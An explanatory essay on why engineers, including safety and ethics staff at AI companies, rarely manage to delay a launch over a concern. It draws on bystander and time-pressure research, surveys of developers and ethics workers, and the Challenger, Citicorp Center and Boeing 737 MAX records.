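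Even an engineer whose job and immigration status are secure may worry about looking foolish. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about the beliefs of AI researchers, writes that "doomer" has become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, used for pessimists who distrust technology and get little done. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026, wrote that he constantly felt "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. His phrase is too general to link to deadlines specifically, but it describes a pressure that involves no threat.

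### Someone else must have checked

The psychologists Darley and Latane studied why witnesses to an emergency often fail to help. In the case they discussed, people watching from their apartments could see lights and figures in other windows but could not tell how the other watchers were reacting. Each could suppose that someone else would act, and each would bear only part of the blame if nobody did. A later meta-analysis, *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduces helping by a small to moderate amount (g = −0.35, where zero means no effect). The effect was weaker when people thought the situation was dangerous.

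During a launch, each group can assume that another will deal with a safety problem. The evaluator reports an odd result and assumes the safety group will weigh it. The safety group assumes the product team will add a filter, and the product team assumes a serious problem would already have stopped the launch. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and listed this kind of fragmentation among the ways ethical review loses influence under competition, along with shorter review times and reviewers who can only advise. The evidence came from governance documents, public statements and reports, so it is a better guide to how companies divide responsibility than to what any engineer was thinking.

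Adding reviewers can make it more likely that nobody raises a concern, because each may rely on the others to do it. Suppose a single reviewer, who knows that nobody else is looking, has a 60% chance of raising a concern and a 40% chance of staying silent. With ten reviewers, each one's chance of raising it might fall to 5%, and the chance that all ten stay silent would then be about 60%.

Engineers can reason the same way about the work itself. If one refuses to finish a launch, a colleague will probably take over, so refusing seems to achieve nothing except damage to the engineer's career. This is often true when one person refuses once. It is less true if that person is a specialist the company can't replace within the week, and no longer true if the colleague also refuses.

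### One engineer's sum

A hypothetical engineer earns $300,000 a year and joined two years ago with $6 million in shares, vesting evenly over four years, so $3 million is still unvested. The $1.5 million a year in shares matches OpenAI's average, but the other figures are invented.

The engineer thinks the launch carries a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the public $20 billion, and that two more weeks of testing would halve that chance. If the engineer is right, the delay would save the public $100 million on average and cost the company $63 million, a net gain of $37 million.

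To get the delay, the engineer must go over the manager's head, with a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of dismissal. A dismissed engineer would lose six months' salary, or $150,000, and about $1.5 million in unvested shares, because a new employer would replace only half of them. The total loss would be $1.65 million, so a 10% chance of dismissal costs $165,000 on average.

A 5% chance of gaining $37 million is worth $1.85 million to the world, about eleven times the engineer's expected cost of objecting. But almost none of that gain goes to the engineer, so a purely selfish one would stay silent. Suppose instead that the engineer cares enough to give up $1 million of personal wealth to guarantee the delay. A 5% chance of the delay is then worth $50,000 to them, less than a third of the expected cost. Even someone this unusually generous would need a 16.5% chance of success before objecting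 made sense.

| | Chance of getting the delay | Worth to the engineer | Risk of dismissal | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects alone | 5% | $50,000 | 10% | $165,000 |
| Objects alone, on a work visa | 5% | $50,000 | 10% | $265,000 |
| Signs a letter with nine colleagues | 40% | $400,000 | 3% | $49,500 |
| Has stop authority | 90% | $900,000 | 10% | $165,000 |

The visa row is based on the assumption that the engineer would pay $2 million to avoid leaving the country and has a 50% chance of finding a new sponsor in time.

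A joint letter helps because managers can't easily replace ten engineers just before a launch. But nine signatures would work nearly as well as ten. If the tenth raises the chance of success only from 38% to 40%, signing is worth $20,000 to that engineer but costs them $49,500, so each engineer would rather let the other nine sign. They can avoid this problem by agreeing not to send the letter until all ten have signed. Any refusal then stops the letter from being sent, so each signature is worth the full $400,000.

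Stop authority makes it worthwhile for the engineer to act alone, even if the risk of dismissal were 50%. This is also true for an engineer who overestimates the danger. If the engineer believes the chance of an accident is 1% but it is really 0.1%, the delay saves the public $10 million and costs the company $63 million, yet the engineer has the same reasons to use the authority as one who is right.

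This calculation leaves out some reasons to speak up. Asking a question in a meeting is much less risky than appealing over a manager's head, and sometimes it is enough. Engineers who stay silent may later have to explain their silence to investigators, or live with having said nothing. Nobody knows the real chance that an objection will succeed, and engineers who have seen one fail may underestimate it.

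### What hurry does to attention

An engineer can make this calculation only after noticing a problem, and hurry may prevent that. In the classic experiment, *From Jerusalem to Jericho* (1973), Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps a wounded stranger after two religious men passed him by. The others had to speak about careers for seminary students. An assistant told some students that they were late, others to go straight over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

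Of the 40 students, 16 offered some help. They included 63% of those with time to spare, 45% of the middle group and 10% of those who were late. The averages in the paper imply that these percentages represent 5 of 8 students, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10. An error in the random assignment had made the middle group too large. If two more of the late students had helped, their rate would have been 30%. Hurry had a statistically significant effect, but a sample this small gives only a rough idea of how large that effect is.

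In the experiment, 53% of the students preparing a talk on the Good Samaritan helped, compared with 29% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and people who retell the experiment often say the topic made no difference. But with 40 people, the test could easily miss a real difference of that size. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that thinking about ethics is useless.

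Later research on time pressure is mixed. *Nonzero-Sum Time Perception Is Associated with Greater Willingness to Help* cites earlier findings that people who are short of time help less. But *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion* describes some studies in which time pressure made adults more cooperative and others in which it made them more selfish. Several laboratories repeated one of the studies that had found more cooperation and only partly reproduced its result, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Project Examines Cooperation Under Time Pressure*. About 65% of the participants did not keep to the time limits, and the result depended on whether the researchers included them. Choosing whether to cooperate is also a different task from noticing a sick stranger, so these studies neither confirm nor refute Darley and Batson.

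The seminary students had only seconds to think, while an engineer has days and may be employed to look for problems, so the percentages are weak evidence about offices. The students' later accounts are more useful. Almost all the hurried ones agreed, on reflection, that the man might have needed help, but many had not realized this as they passed him. An evaluator with forty results to read by Friday could miss a strange one in the same way, and would then have no concern to raise. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of AI practitioners, describes deadlines and performance targets as narrowing their moral reasoning.

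Other students seemed to notice the man and appeared anxious after walking on. They were hurrying because the experimenter was depending on them, and Darley and Batson concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why they didn't stop. An evaluator who considers asking for two more weeks faces a similar conflict. The request would let down colleagues who have worked weekends to meet the date, and the evaluator knows them much better than the strangers whom the delay might protect.

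### Reasons to keep the date

Managers who keep to a deadline against an engineer's advice can be right, and an engineer who partly believes the managers' reasons needs little pressure to go along.

Many concerns turn out to be unfounded. Suppose a company hears 50 concerns in a year, of which five are serious. A two-week delay for each would total 100 weeks, 90 of which would protect nobody. The engineer who raises a concern may also know only one part of the product and be unaware that another team has already fixed the problem.

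But a launch without an accident is weak evidence that the concern was unfounded. A company that ignores a 1% risk of an accident at each of 20 launches has an 82% chance of getting through them all without one. OpenAI alone shipped more than 20 model updates in the year to February 2026, by Tech Brew's count, so managers could quickly become confident whether or not their confidence was justified. Finding the five serious concerns also requires examining the other 45, and the schedule has to leave time for that.

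A second argument for keeping the date is that companies learn more from releasing a model in steps, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, than from testing it longer in private. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. Testers who hold 5,000 conversations have about a 5% chance of seeing it. A limited release that produces a million conversations should turn up about ten cases, and the company can fix the fault before it gives more people access. Frequent small releases also give schools, hospitals and lawmakers time to adjust, whereas holding models back for a year means they face a much bigger change all at once.

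Iterative deployment works for harms that people notice quickly and the company can undo. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but nobody can withdraw a pathogen, or a model whose files thousands of people have downloaded. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before there was any release to learn from. Someone must also be free to stop between the steps, because if the full launch date can't move, a limited release only starts the launch earlier. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI's safety team, has also criticised iterative deployment.

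The argument about rivals probably appeals most to engineers who care about safety, because it makes delay look dangerous. In this argument, a careful company that falls behind loses customers, then researchers, and eventually its influence on AI regulation, and a company that tests less ends up with the most powerful model. *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that Anthropic would "lose and stop existing as a company" if it stood aside.

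Every AI company can cite its rivals' speed as a reason to hurry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the result "a really bad equilibrium" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Even a laboratory that wants to be responsible has to fear that others will cut corners to catch up, he wrote, and so they all speed up. On the day Adler announced his departure in January 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some releases in response to a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's rivals could then cite its new dates as a reason to hurry. Adler wanted regulation to break the cycle, since no single company could safely do so by slowing down on its own.

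Amodei was also talking about sitting out the competition, while an engineer who objects to a deadline may want only two more weeks. Launches slip by that much anyway, and companies survive. A manager can fairly reply that two weeks at each of six launches a year adds up to twelve weeks, which is a lot of time to give competitors. The engineer then has to show why this launch needs the time more than the other five.

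## What do engineers do when they have a concern?

Engineers with a concern have many options between keeping quiet and resigning, and managers never hear about some of what they do. The fullest account is *It's about power* by Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), who asked software engineers to describe an ethical concern about a system they had to work on and what they did about it. They received 115 survey responses in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents.

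The researchers advertised for volunteers on Twitter, on programming forums and at a developer meetup, so the answers show what engineers do but not how often they do it. Only one interviewee worked for a technology giant at the time, though most were building some kind of "smart" machine. Their most common worries were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. Few of the stories involve a deadline, but an engineer who wants to move a launch date has much the same options.

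### From a technical fix to turning down the job

Engineers can propose a technical fix without arguing about whether the project should go ahead. One engineer's client wanted software that rounded down a property's map coordinates before deciding whether the property qualified for flood insurance. Rounding could put a house on the wrong side of a boundary and deny its owner cover. The engineer proposed adding a "maybe" to the yes and no answers for houses near the boundary, so that someone would check them. The client told him she didn't care. His manager reprimanded him for speaking out of turn and threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

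Other engineers put their concerns in terms that managers already cared about. A machine-learning researcher worried that software for identifying faces would lead to bias and surveillance. He told his managers this, but also argued that the team was too small to build it and suggested the easier task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. They agreed, although the argument about team size would not have worked if the company had hired more people.

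An engineer at an aid organisation appealed to values instead. Worried that a job-matching app did too little to vet employers, the engineer quoted the organisation's own code of ethics to senior managers and asked them to investigate or "pump the brakes". A director answered that the engineer's career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". The wording may not explain why this engineer failed and the other succeeded, because dropping a difficult task saves money while stopping to investigate costs money.

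Some engineers did the work badly on purpose. One who had to build a tool for getting emails past spam filters made a poor one. Another only pretended to finish a task. People who did this tended to feel that they could not change the decision, and were often looking for another job. If the launch date is fixed, the tactic would backfire for an evaluator at an AI company, because slow testing means fewer tests.

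Moving to another project is safer, at least for engineers who are senior enough to have a choice and whose companies have other work. One employer let anyone opt out of working on military software. But the original project then continues with one fewer critic. One engineer wrote, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

Engineers usually resigned only after managers had rejected a fix or an appeal. The effect on the project depended largely on how hard they were to replace. One consultant left a project for finding customers likely to take on debts they could not afford, and believed it would fail because nobody else on the team could write software well enough to finish it. An engineer who turned down a contract learned that the company had hired someone else, and later wished they had taken the work and done it badly.

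Turning down a job is easier than leaving one, but it still means giving up the pay. For *Entering the Techlash*, Sarder and Fiesler (2022) interviewed 12 computing students who were about to graduate, and almost all said they would overlook most ethical problems for a high salary. One had rejected a job at Tesla because of reports about how it treated women and minorities, reasoning that an intern couldn't change anything. A company that puts off applicants like this one loses people who might have criticized it from the inside.

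### A refused update and a rejected fix

Widder and colleagues' study includes a case that closely resembles a deadline conflict at an AI company. An engineer working on hospital software thought that managers were rushing out an update and that this could harm patients. The engineer told a manager to give them a written warning or fire them, because "I'm not going to put patients' lives at risk" for money. The managers then reconsidered whether the update was necessary.

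The refusal led to a review, but Widder and colleagues don't report what the managers decided, so it's unclear whether it stopped the launch. The engineer is also the only source for the story. Still, the threat was probably sincere, because the same person resigned from a consulting project after being asked to do something illegal.

Another engineer made a smaller request to a more sympathetic manager. The manager wanted a workplace app to show where employees were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer suggested drawing a virtual boundary around the work site and switching off the tracking whenever a phone left it. The manager agreed that the company could not monitor people's comings and goings, but refused to approve the fix, saying it was too much work. The engineer resigned and later heard that the client had cancelled his project.

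The outcomes may have differed only because the danger to patients was graver than the loss of privacy. But the managers were also in different positions. The hospital manager needed the engineer's work to release the update, so a refusal delayed it until the manager gave in or found someone else. The other manager could get his way by doing nothing, because the app would go out without the fix unless he set aside time for it. His engineer lost the argument about resources even though he had already accepted that the harm was real.

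An evaluator who wants two more weeks of tests has little leverage if the launch can go ahead without them. The evaluator has more if the company's rules require a finished report before launch, because the evaluator can withhold the report. Even then, a manager can ask for a shorter report or ask another evaluator to write it.

### What decided the outcome

The more of the business a concern called into question, the harder it was to resolve.

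| What the engineer questioned | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A simulation of construction cranes gave wrong results | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Virtual-reality software made no provision for people who could use only one hand | The engineer heard that "nobody asked for it" |
| A whole product | An engineer suspected that telecoms equipment was helping a US intelligence agency track people | The engineer saw no way to change a product already in use, and worked less hard |
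| The business itself | An engineer objected to payday lending, the business of the company he worked for | He thought that raising it would amount to asking the founders to close the company |

The same engineer reported the crane bug and tried unsuccessfully to change the flood insurance software. He was presumably about as persuasive both times, but his listeners had different interests. Several well-publicised crane accidents had made everyone nervous about the simulations, whereas the insurance client saw no problem.

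A request for two more weeks of testing belongs near the top of the table, because the engineer making it accepts that the company will build and sell the model. The concern that no amount of testing could make the model safe belongs near the bottom, and a short delay wouldn't resolve it. Even a modest request can fail, as the one about tracking did, if someone has to pay for it.

Money affected whether engineers acted. One could afford to leave because of a life insurance payment after his father's death, and another because his parents had promised not to let him become homeless. Respondents with families to support said they had less choice. One interviewee said that Indian engineers who lose a job while on an H-1B visa often take whatever work is available because they have so little time to find it. An engineer in that position can hardly give a manager the kind of ultimatum the hospital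 engineer gave.

Workplace culture had a less predictable effect. Engineers found it easier to speak up where they trusted their managers and could reach executives, and harder where managers were hostile or had called ethics discussions a waste of time. But some found it harder to object to a friendly boss. One interviewee said working remotely had helped him escalate a concern, because he felt less attached to his manager and cared less about the manager's opinion. A team that has become close while working late to meet a launch date may therefore hear fewer objections than a less friendly one.

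Incentives worked against engineers most clearly at firms that were short of money or did contract work for clients. Consultants felt pressure to please the client because their firm hoped for more work. One interviewee's former employer had started selling user data to advertisers while scrambling for revenue. The interviewee said that almost everyone would choose doing something uncomfortable over closing the business.

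Acting on a concern could hurt even engineers who kept their careers. The flood insurance engineer, who left more than one job over ethical concerns, recalled being so distressed that he vomited in the car park before work. Afterwards he avoided getting too involved in new jobs so that they would be easier to leave. Keeping that distance may protect an engineer, but an engineer who does so is also less likely to notice the next problem or to have the standing to argue about it.

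### Three in four would build it

The engineers in Widder and colleagues' study had all faced a real concern, while Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked a larger group about a hypothetical one. In mid-2024 they surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider San Francisco Bay Area, 60% of whom worked for large technology firms. They asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could also help to spy on citizens. In response, 74% said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

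These percentages are weak evidence about deadlines, because the question was hypothetical and concerned surveillance, with no launch date to weigh. Miklian and Hoelscher acknowledge that the sample was not random, so the usual margin of error for 421 people, about four percentage points, does not account for the main source of uncertainty. People may also overstate in a survey how willing they are to object to a manager, in which case fewer than 26% would do so. But more people might object to a deadline, because asking for two more weeks is milder than refusing to build something.

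The 74% also doesn't seem to be the share who would keep quiet. One possible answer was to build the feature "without significant objection", which more than half of the developers at social media and advertising firms chose, a higher proportion than in other sectors. Some of the others would presumably have protested first and then done the work. More than half of the whole sample also said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so developers who comply often have misgivings.

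Even if each member of a team of five had only a 26% chance of refusing or escalating, and they all decided independently, there would be a 78% chance that at least one of them would do so. The chance that all five would is about one in 840. Managers would therefore usually hear an objection, but could almost always find someone to finish the work. In practice, colleagues influence one another. One refusal may encourage others, or all five may wait for somebody else to speak.

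### Staff hired to raise concerns

Some technology companies employ people to find ethical problems in AI products. These staff deal mostly with unfairness, privacy and harmful content rather than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, but they face launch deadlines too. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff. Product teams were generally friendly to them until their advice threatened to delay a launch. One interviewee said the usual answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch."

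Some of the conflict arose because product teams asked ethics staff for advice too late, often when they had already trained a model and were about to release it. Major changes were then expensive, and the ethics staff looked like the cause of the delay. One ethics worker thought that being involved earlier would remove most of the anger, but wondered why teams kept coming so late. Ali and colleagues found some likely reasons: leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations, and promotions depended on meeting those dates and improving the product's performance figures.

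In earlier interviews the work was even less organised. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues spoke to 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of the 26 did their ethics work as volunteers, on top of their official jobs. Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release, and the company set up a full-time team only because of their results. Until then, each company had relied on volunteers to check models shortly before launch, sometimes at a risk to their careers.

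Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a machine-learning conference, where participants in the discussion recommended, among other things, letting people at every level of an organisation veto a project, which is close to stop authority. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, so their support for a veto isn't surprising, and product managers might have disagreed.

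By 2023, some companies had made an ethics review a formal step before release, much like a security review. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people at eight companies between February and July 2023. The review gave ethics staff more influence but not the final decision. A scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures described joining the preparations for a major launch, where the ethics team was told "You have 3 months before we ship" and warned that its findings would make no difference. A product manager in the same study tried to track upcoming launches to plan the ethics work, but other teams sometimes kept their release dates secret.

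Many ethics staff bargained over which fixes had to come before the launch and which could wait for later releases, instead of asking for a delay. This is sensible if the harm is mild and the company does the later work. But product teams set goals for periods of two weeks to three months, so they could repeatedly put off a fix that needed longer. Suppose a product has 12 known problems, and the company fixes four before launch and four more before each of the next two releases. All 12 are then fixed, but if each of those two releases adds three new problems, six remain.

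Product teams also liked quick patches. One company added a list of blocked words before demonstrating new products in public, and the list broke other systems. A scientist estimated that product teams would choose such patches nine times out of ten if nobody from the ethics team was involved. Staff had already found some of the problems that made the news after companies released generative AI products, but the companies had not made them a priority.

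Ethics staff changed some decisions. In one case, they wanted a generative AI product to block certain sensitive requests and answers because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw the function as an exciting selling point. After some argument, it kept the function but followed the ethics team's advice to add safeguards to other parts of the system.

Some of the staff did not want to decide such questions themselves. Several told Ahlawat and colleagues that their job was to provide good information and that product managers were better placed to weigh it against usefulness and cost. One agreed with launching a new technology under an "experimental" label, because users would expect mistakes and the company would not have to fix everything first. That argument is fair when a product's mistakes are merely annoying, but weaker when they could injure people who never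 agreed to take part in the experiment.

The law was the most effective argument ethics staff had. According to one interviewee, if a single lawyer says a measure is legally required, it goes ahead no matter how many executives dislike it. Another said there was "virtually no way" to get a fairness fix approved if it badly damaged the product and posed no legal risk in the near future. A public scandal could also give ethics staff unusual power for a while. Otherwise, they often presented ethics as product quality. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. This can work for a safeguard that customers will appreciate, but most customers won't find a product better because it had two more weeks of testing for biological risk.

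Ethics staff also tended to carry the burden of proof. A former intern at a company that made money from user engagement told Ali and colleagues that his job was to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restraining it. He never saw evidence strong enough to show this, and without it the company still prioritized engagement. An evaluator who has only days to prove that an untested model is dangerous faces the same difficulty.

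Repeated defeats can wear people down. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a doctoral dissertation on bias in AI, describes the emotional and moral fatigue of practitioners who keep raising fairness at companies that prioritize speed. One was tired of raising it when "every meeting ends with KPIs and deadlines" (KPIs are performance targets). Another spoke of becoming "the conscience in the room". The fatigue was a side finding in a very small study, which gives its number of interviewees as nine in some places and eleven in another, and one participant described a workplace that had successfully built ethics checks into its routine. But the finding suggests how people who keep objecting could fall silent without any threat from a manager. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues, who had started the ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and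 had no protection if he did.

### The missing survey

Very little of this evidence comes from the companies that build the most powerful models. Miklian and Hoelscher's respondents include staff of large technology firms, but the results don't separate AI laboratories from the rest. Ali and colleagues kept their interviewees' employers secret. Ahlawat and colleagues describe their eight companies as mainly social media firms and suppliers of business software, and they finished interviewing in the same year Anthropic published the first safety framework. These studies don't show whether an evaluator at OpenAI or Google DeepMind today would be taken more seriously than the ethics staff were.

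Secrecy is one reason for the gap in evidence. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who declined mentioned non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People who know the most about unreleased products are the most likely to be missing from the interviews.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has developed a survey with Coventry University to fill this gap. Its questions for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta cover the concerns they know of, what stops people from speaking up and how their company evaluates a concern. AIWI has promised a report, but a search in early December 2026 found no published results.

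When results appear, they will come from volunteers, as in the other surveys. AIWI plans to screen out impostors by asking about trivial details that only an insider would know. It also says it will monitor "metadata on survey completion", although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same page, and nervous employees might notice the contradiction. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare or rank the companies, so the report probably won't show whether delaying a launch is easier for engineers at one laboratory than at another.

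## What do engineering disasters show about objecting to a schedule?

When an engineering failure kills people, investigators can demand emails, charts and testimony like those AI companies keep private. The records on the space shuttle Challenger, the Boeing 737 MAX and Uber's self-driving cars therefore show in more detail than any survey of AI staff how organisations responded to warnings. In all three cases, someone raised a concern and the organisation carried on. At the Citicorp Center, a New York skyscraper, however, an engineer's warning led to repairs.

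### Challenger: thirty minutes to change a recommendation

The space shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, made the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that the forecast for Challenger's launch the next morning was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C). Cold rubber is stiffer and fills a gap more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

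Thiokol and NASA staff argued about the launch in a teleconference that began at about 8:45 that evening. Most of what follows comes from their testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

Boisjoly's main evidence was a January 1985 flight at 53°F. Gas had leaked past the first O-ring in a joint on each booster and turned the grease "jet black" along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more, but he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA staff asked him to. He had been trying since October to get data on how quickly cold O-rings spring back. He could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base". NASA also had two tests in which O-rings sealed at 30°F, though in a test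 device rather than a real joint.

When the Rogers Commission included the flights without damage, it found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all four flights at 63°F or below. This is a much stronger case than a comparison of two leaks. It still doesn't show what would happen at 26°F, because no shuttle had launched near that temperature.

Bob Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Larry Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said the rule might force NASA to wait until April. Even so, the engineers' objection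 had prevailed as of about 10:30 p.m.

Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnie Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot, but each stopped when he saw that he wasn't persuading them. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch. When the teleconference resumed, they admitted that the data were inconclusive. A NASA manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

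Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Marshall had always made Thiokol show that it was ready to fly, but that evening, he recalled, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He didn't notice the change until days afterwards. Boisjoly was warning of a higher risk, but the managers wanted proof that the seals would fail. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have found such proof. Challenger's boosters had six of these joints and five of them held, so even on the flight that killed the crew, cold did not make every seal fail.

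NASA's officials had some grounds for questioning the engineers' objection. They told the commission that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Hardy thought the discussion was no rougher than many others before launches, and Boisjoly accepted that managers may hear an engineer out and then decide. Asking an engineer for better evidence is part of a reviewer's job, but it was a mistake to treat the lack of good evidence about cold O-rings as a reason to fly.

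The people with the power to stop the launch never heard the argument. Reinartz decided not to escalate it. At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings because he considered that question settled. William Lucas, who ran Marshall, heard at five in the morning that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. Lucas was speaking in hindsight, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

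### Overruled, or used to the damage?

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the dominant reading of the commission's findings on the Challenger accident has been that managers under pressure overruled engineers who knew better. The sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed this reading in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that NASA's managers had made a disastrous mistake without knowingly doing wrong, and that the mistake had developed over years through a process she called the normalization of deviance.

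Engineers can come to accept damage gradually. They find damage that the design doesn't allow for, study it, fix what they can and fly again. When the flight returns safely, they treat that amount of damage as acceptable and judge the next case against it instead of against the original design. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that Thiokol and NASA relied on a heat-resistant putty to protect the O-rings, and that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. A similar drift could happen with AI models. If a company approved each new model as long as it gave dangerous answers no more than 20% more often than the last one, the rate could rise from 1% to just over 6% after ten releases without anyone approving a large increase.

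The testimony contains good evidence for Vaughan's account. In July 1985 Mulloy imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until someone dealt with the O-ring problem, and then waived it for six flights in a row. Waiving it became routine, and neither Aldrich nor his superior knew the constraint existed. Boisjoly had accepted some damage too. According to the Online Ethics Center, he had written to Lund about the joints in July 1985. But the chart he showed the night before the launch came from an earlier presentation that also gave reasons for considering it safe to keep flying. He called part of it his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances".

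Vaughan's explanation, that the engineers had got used to the damage, fits the years before the Challenger launch better than the evening before it. By that evening the engineers had recognised that this flight was outside their experience and had persuaded their vice president to oppose it. He changed his mind only after the customer complained. The two accounts suggest different remedies. If managers overruled engineers who saw the danger, giving the engineers authority to stop the launch would have saved the crew. But if the engineers had also got used to the damage, they might still have let the earlier flights go ahead, and one of those could have failed instead. Someone who had not got used to the damage would have been more likely to object in 1985.

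### Citicorp Center: a repair at night

William LeMessurier designed the structural frame of the 59-storey Citicorp Center, which opened in 1977. Because a church kept one corner of the site, the tower stands on columns under the middle of each side instead of under its corners. In June 1978, a question from an engineering student led LeMessurier to recheck his work. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (Morgenstern, 1995), the magazine article that made the story public, reports that he found he had misjudged the effect of some winds and the strength of the joints. Alan Davenport, an expert on wind and tall buildings, confirmed the danger. Winds strong enough to bring the tower down would come about once every 16 years (Design Observer, 2006), which means an almost 50% chance within ten years.

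LeMessurier told the bank, which agreed to repairs. Welders strengthened the joints at night and stopped at daybreak, before the office workers arrived.

He had several advantages that Boisjoly lacked. He could give the bank a number that a respected outsider had checked. He was also reporting his own mistake, at some risk to his reputation, so nobody could suspect him of exaggerating to get his way. The bank owned the tower and would suffer the losses and lawsuits if it collapsed, and it could keep the building open during the repair. The approaching hurricane season was also a reason to act quickly, whereas a deadline is usually a reason not to make changes.

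For years LeMessurier was a model of good conduct. An engineering journal reprinted *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1997) with an abstract that praised him. The architect Eugene Kremer was less sure, and subtitled his critique, *(Re)Examining the Citicorp Case*, "Ethical Paragon or Chimera". The obvious complaint is secrecy. According to 99% Invisible's *Structural Integrity*, nobody told the tower's occupants or the public about the danger, even as Hurricane Ella moved up the coast, and a newspaper strike helped keep the story quiet. An announcement might have caused a panic, but without one, people who worked in the building or lived nearby could not decide for themselves whether to stay away, and other engineers had to wait 17 years to learn from the error.

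Michael Greenburg's later book *The Great Miscalculation*, which draws on LeMessurier's private file, also makes the story less heroic by describing less flattering motives and manoeuvres. ENR, an engineering magazine, judged that the book takes away some, but not all, of the credit he received.

There may not have been a serious danger. The architect Lee DeCarolis, who has described his own part in the story, cites recent reassessments by the engineer Dat Duthinh and writes that the student "may have brought attention to a non-existing problem". If so, the repair, the one clear success among these cases, was unnecessary. LeMessurier still acted reasonably on what he knew in 1978, but an engineer who persuades others to change a decision may still be wrong about the danger.

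### Boeing: questions that never became objections

Boeing hurried to develop the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted pilots of older 737s to fly it without simulator training. New software called MCAS could automatically push the plane's nose down based on readings from a single external sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of Boeing's decisions. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, but much of it rests on Boeing's own emails and presentations, which are harder to dismiss.

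Boeing's managers put a countdown clock in the conference room where they held technical reviews. The programme's general manager called the clock "an excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day".

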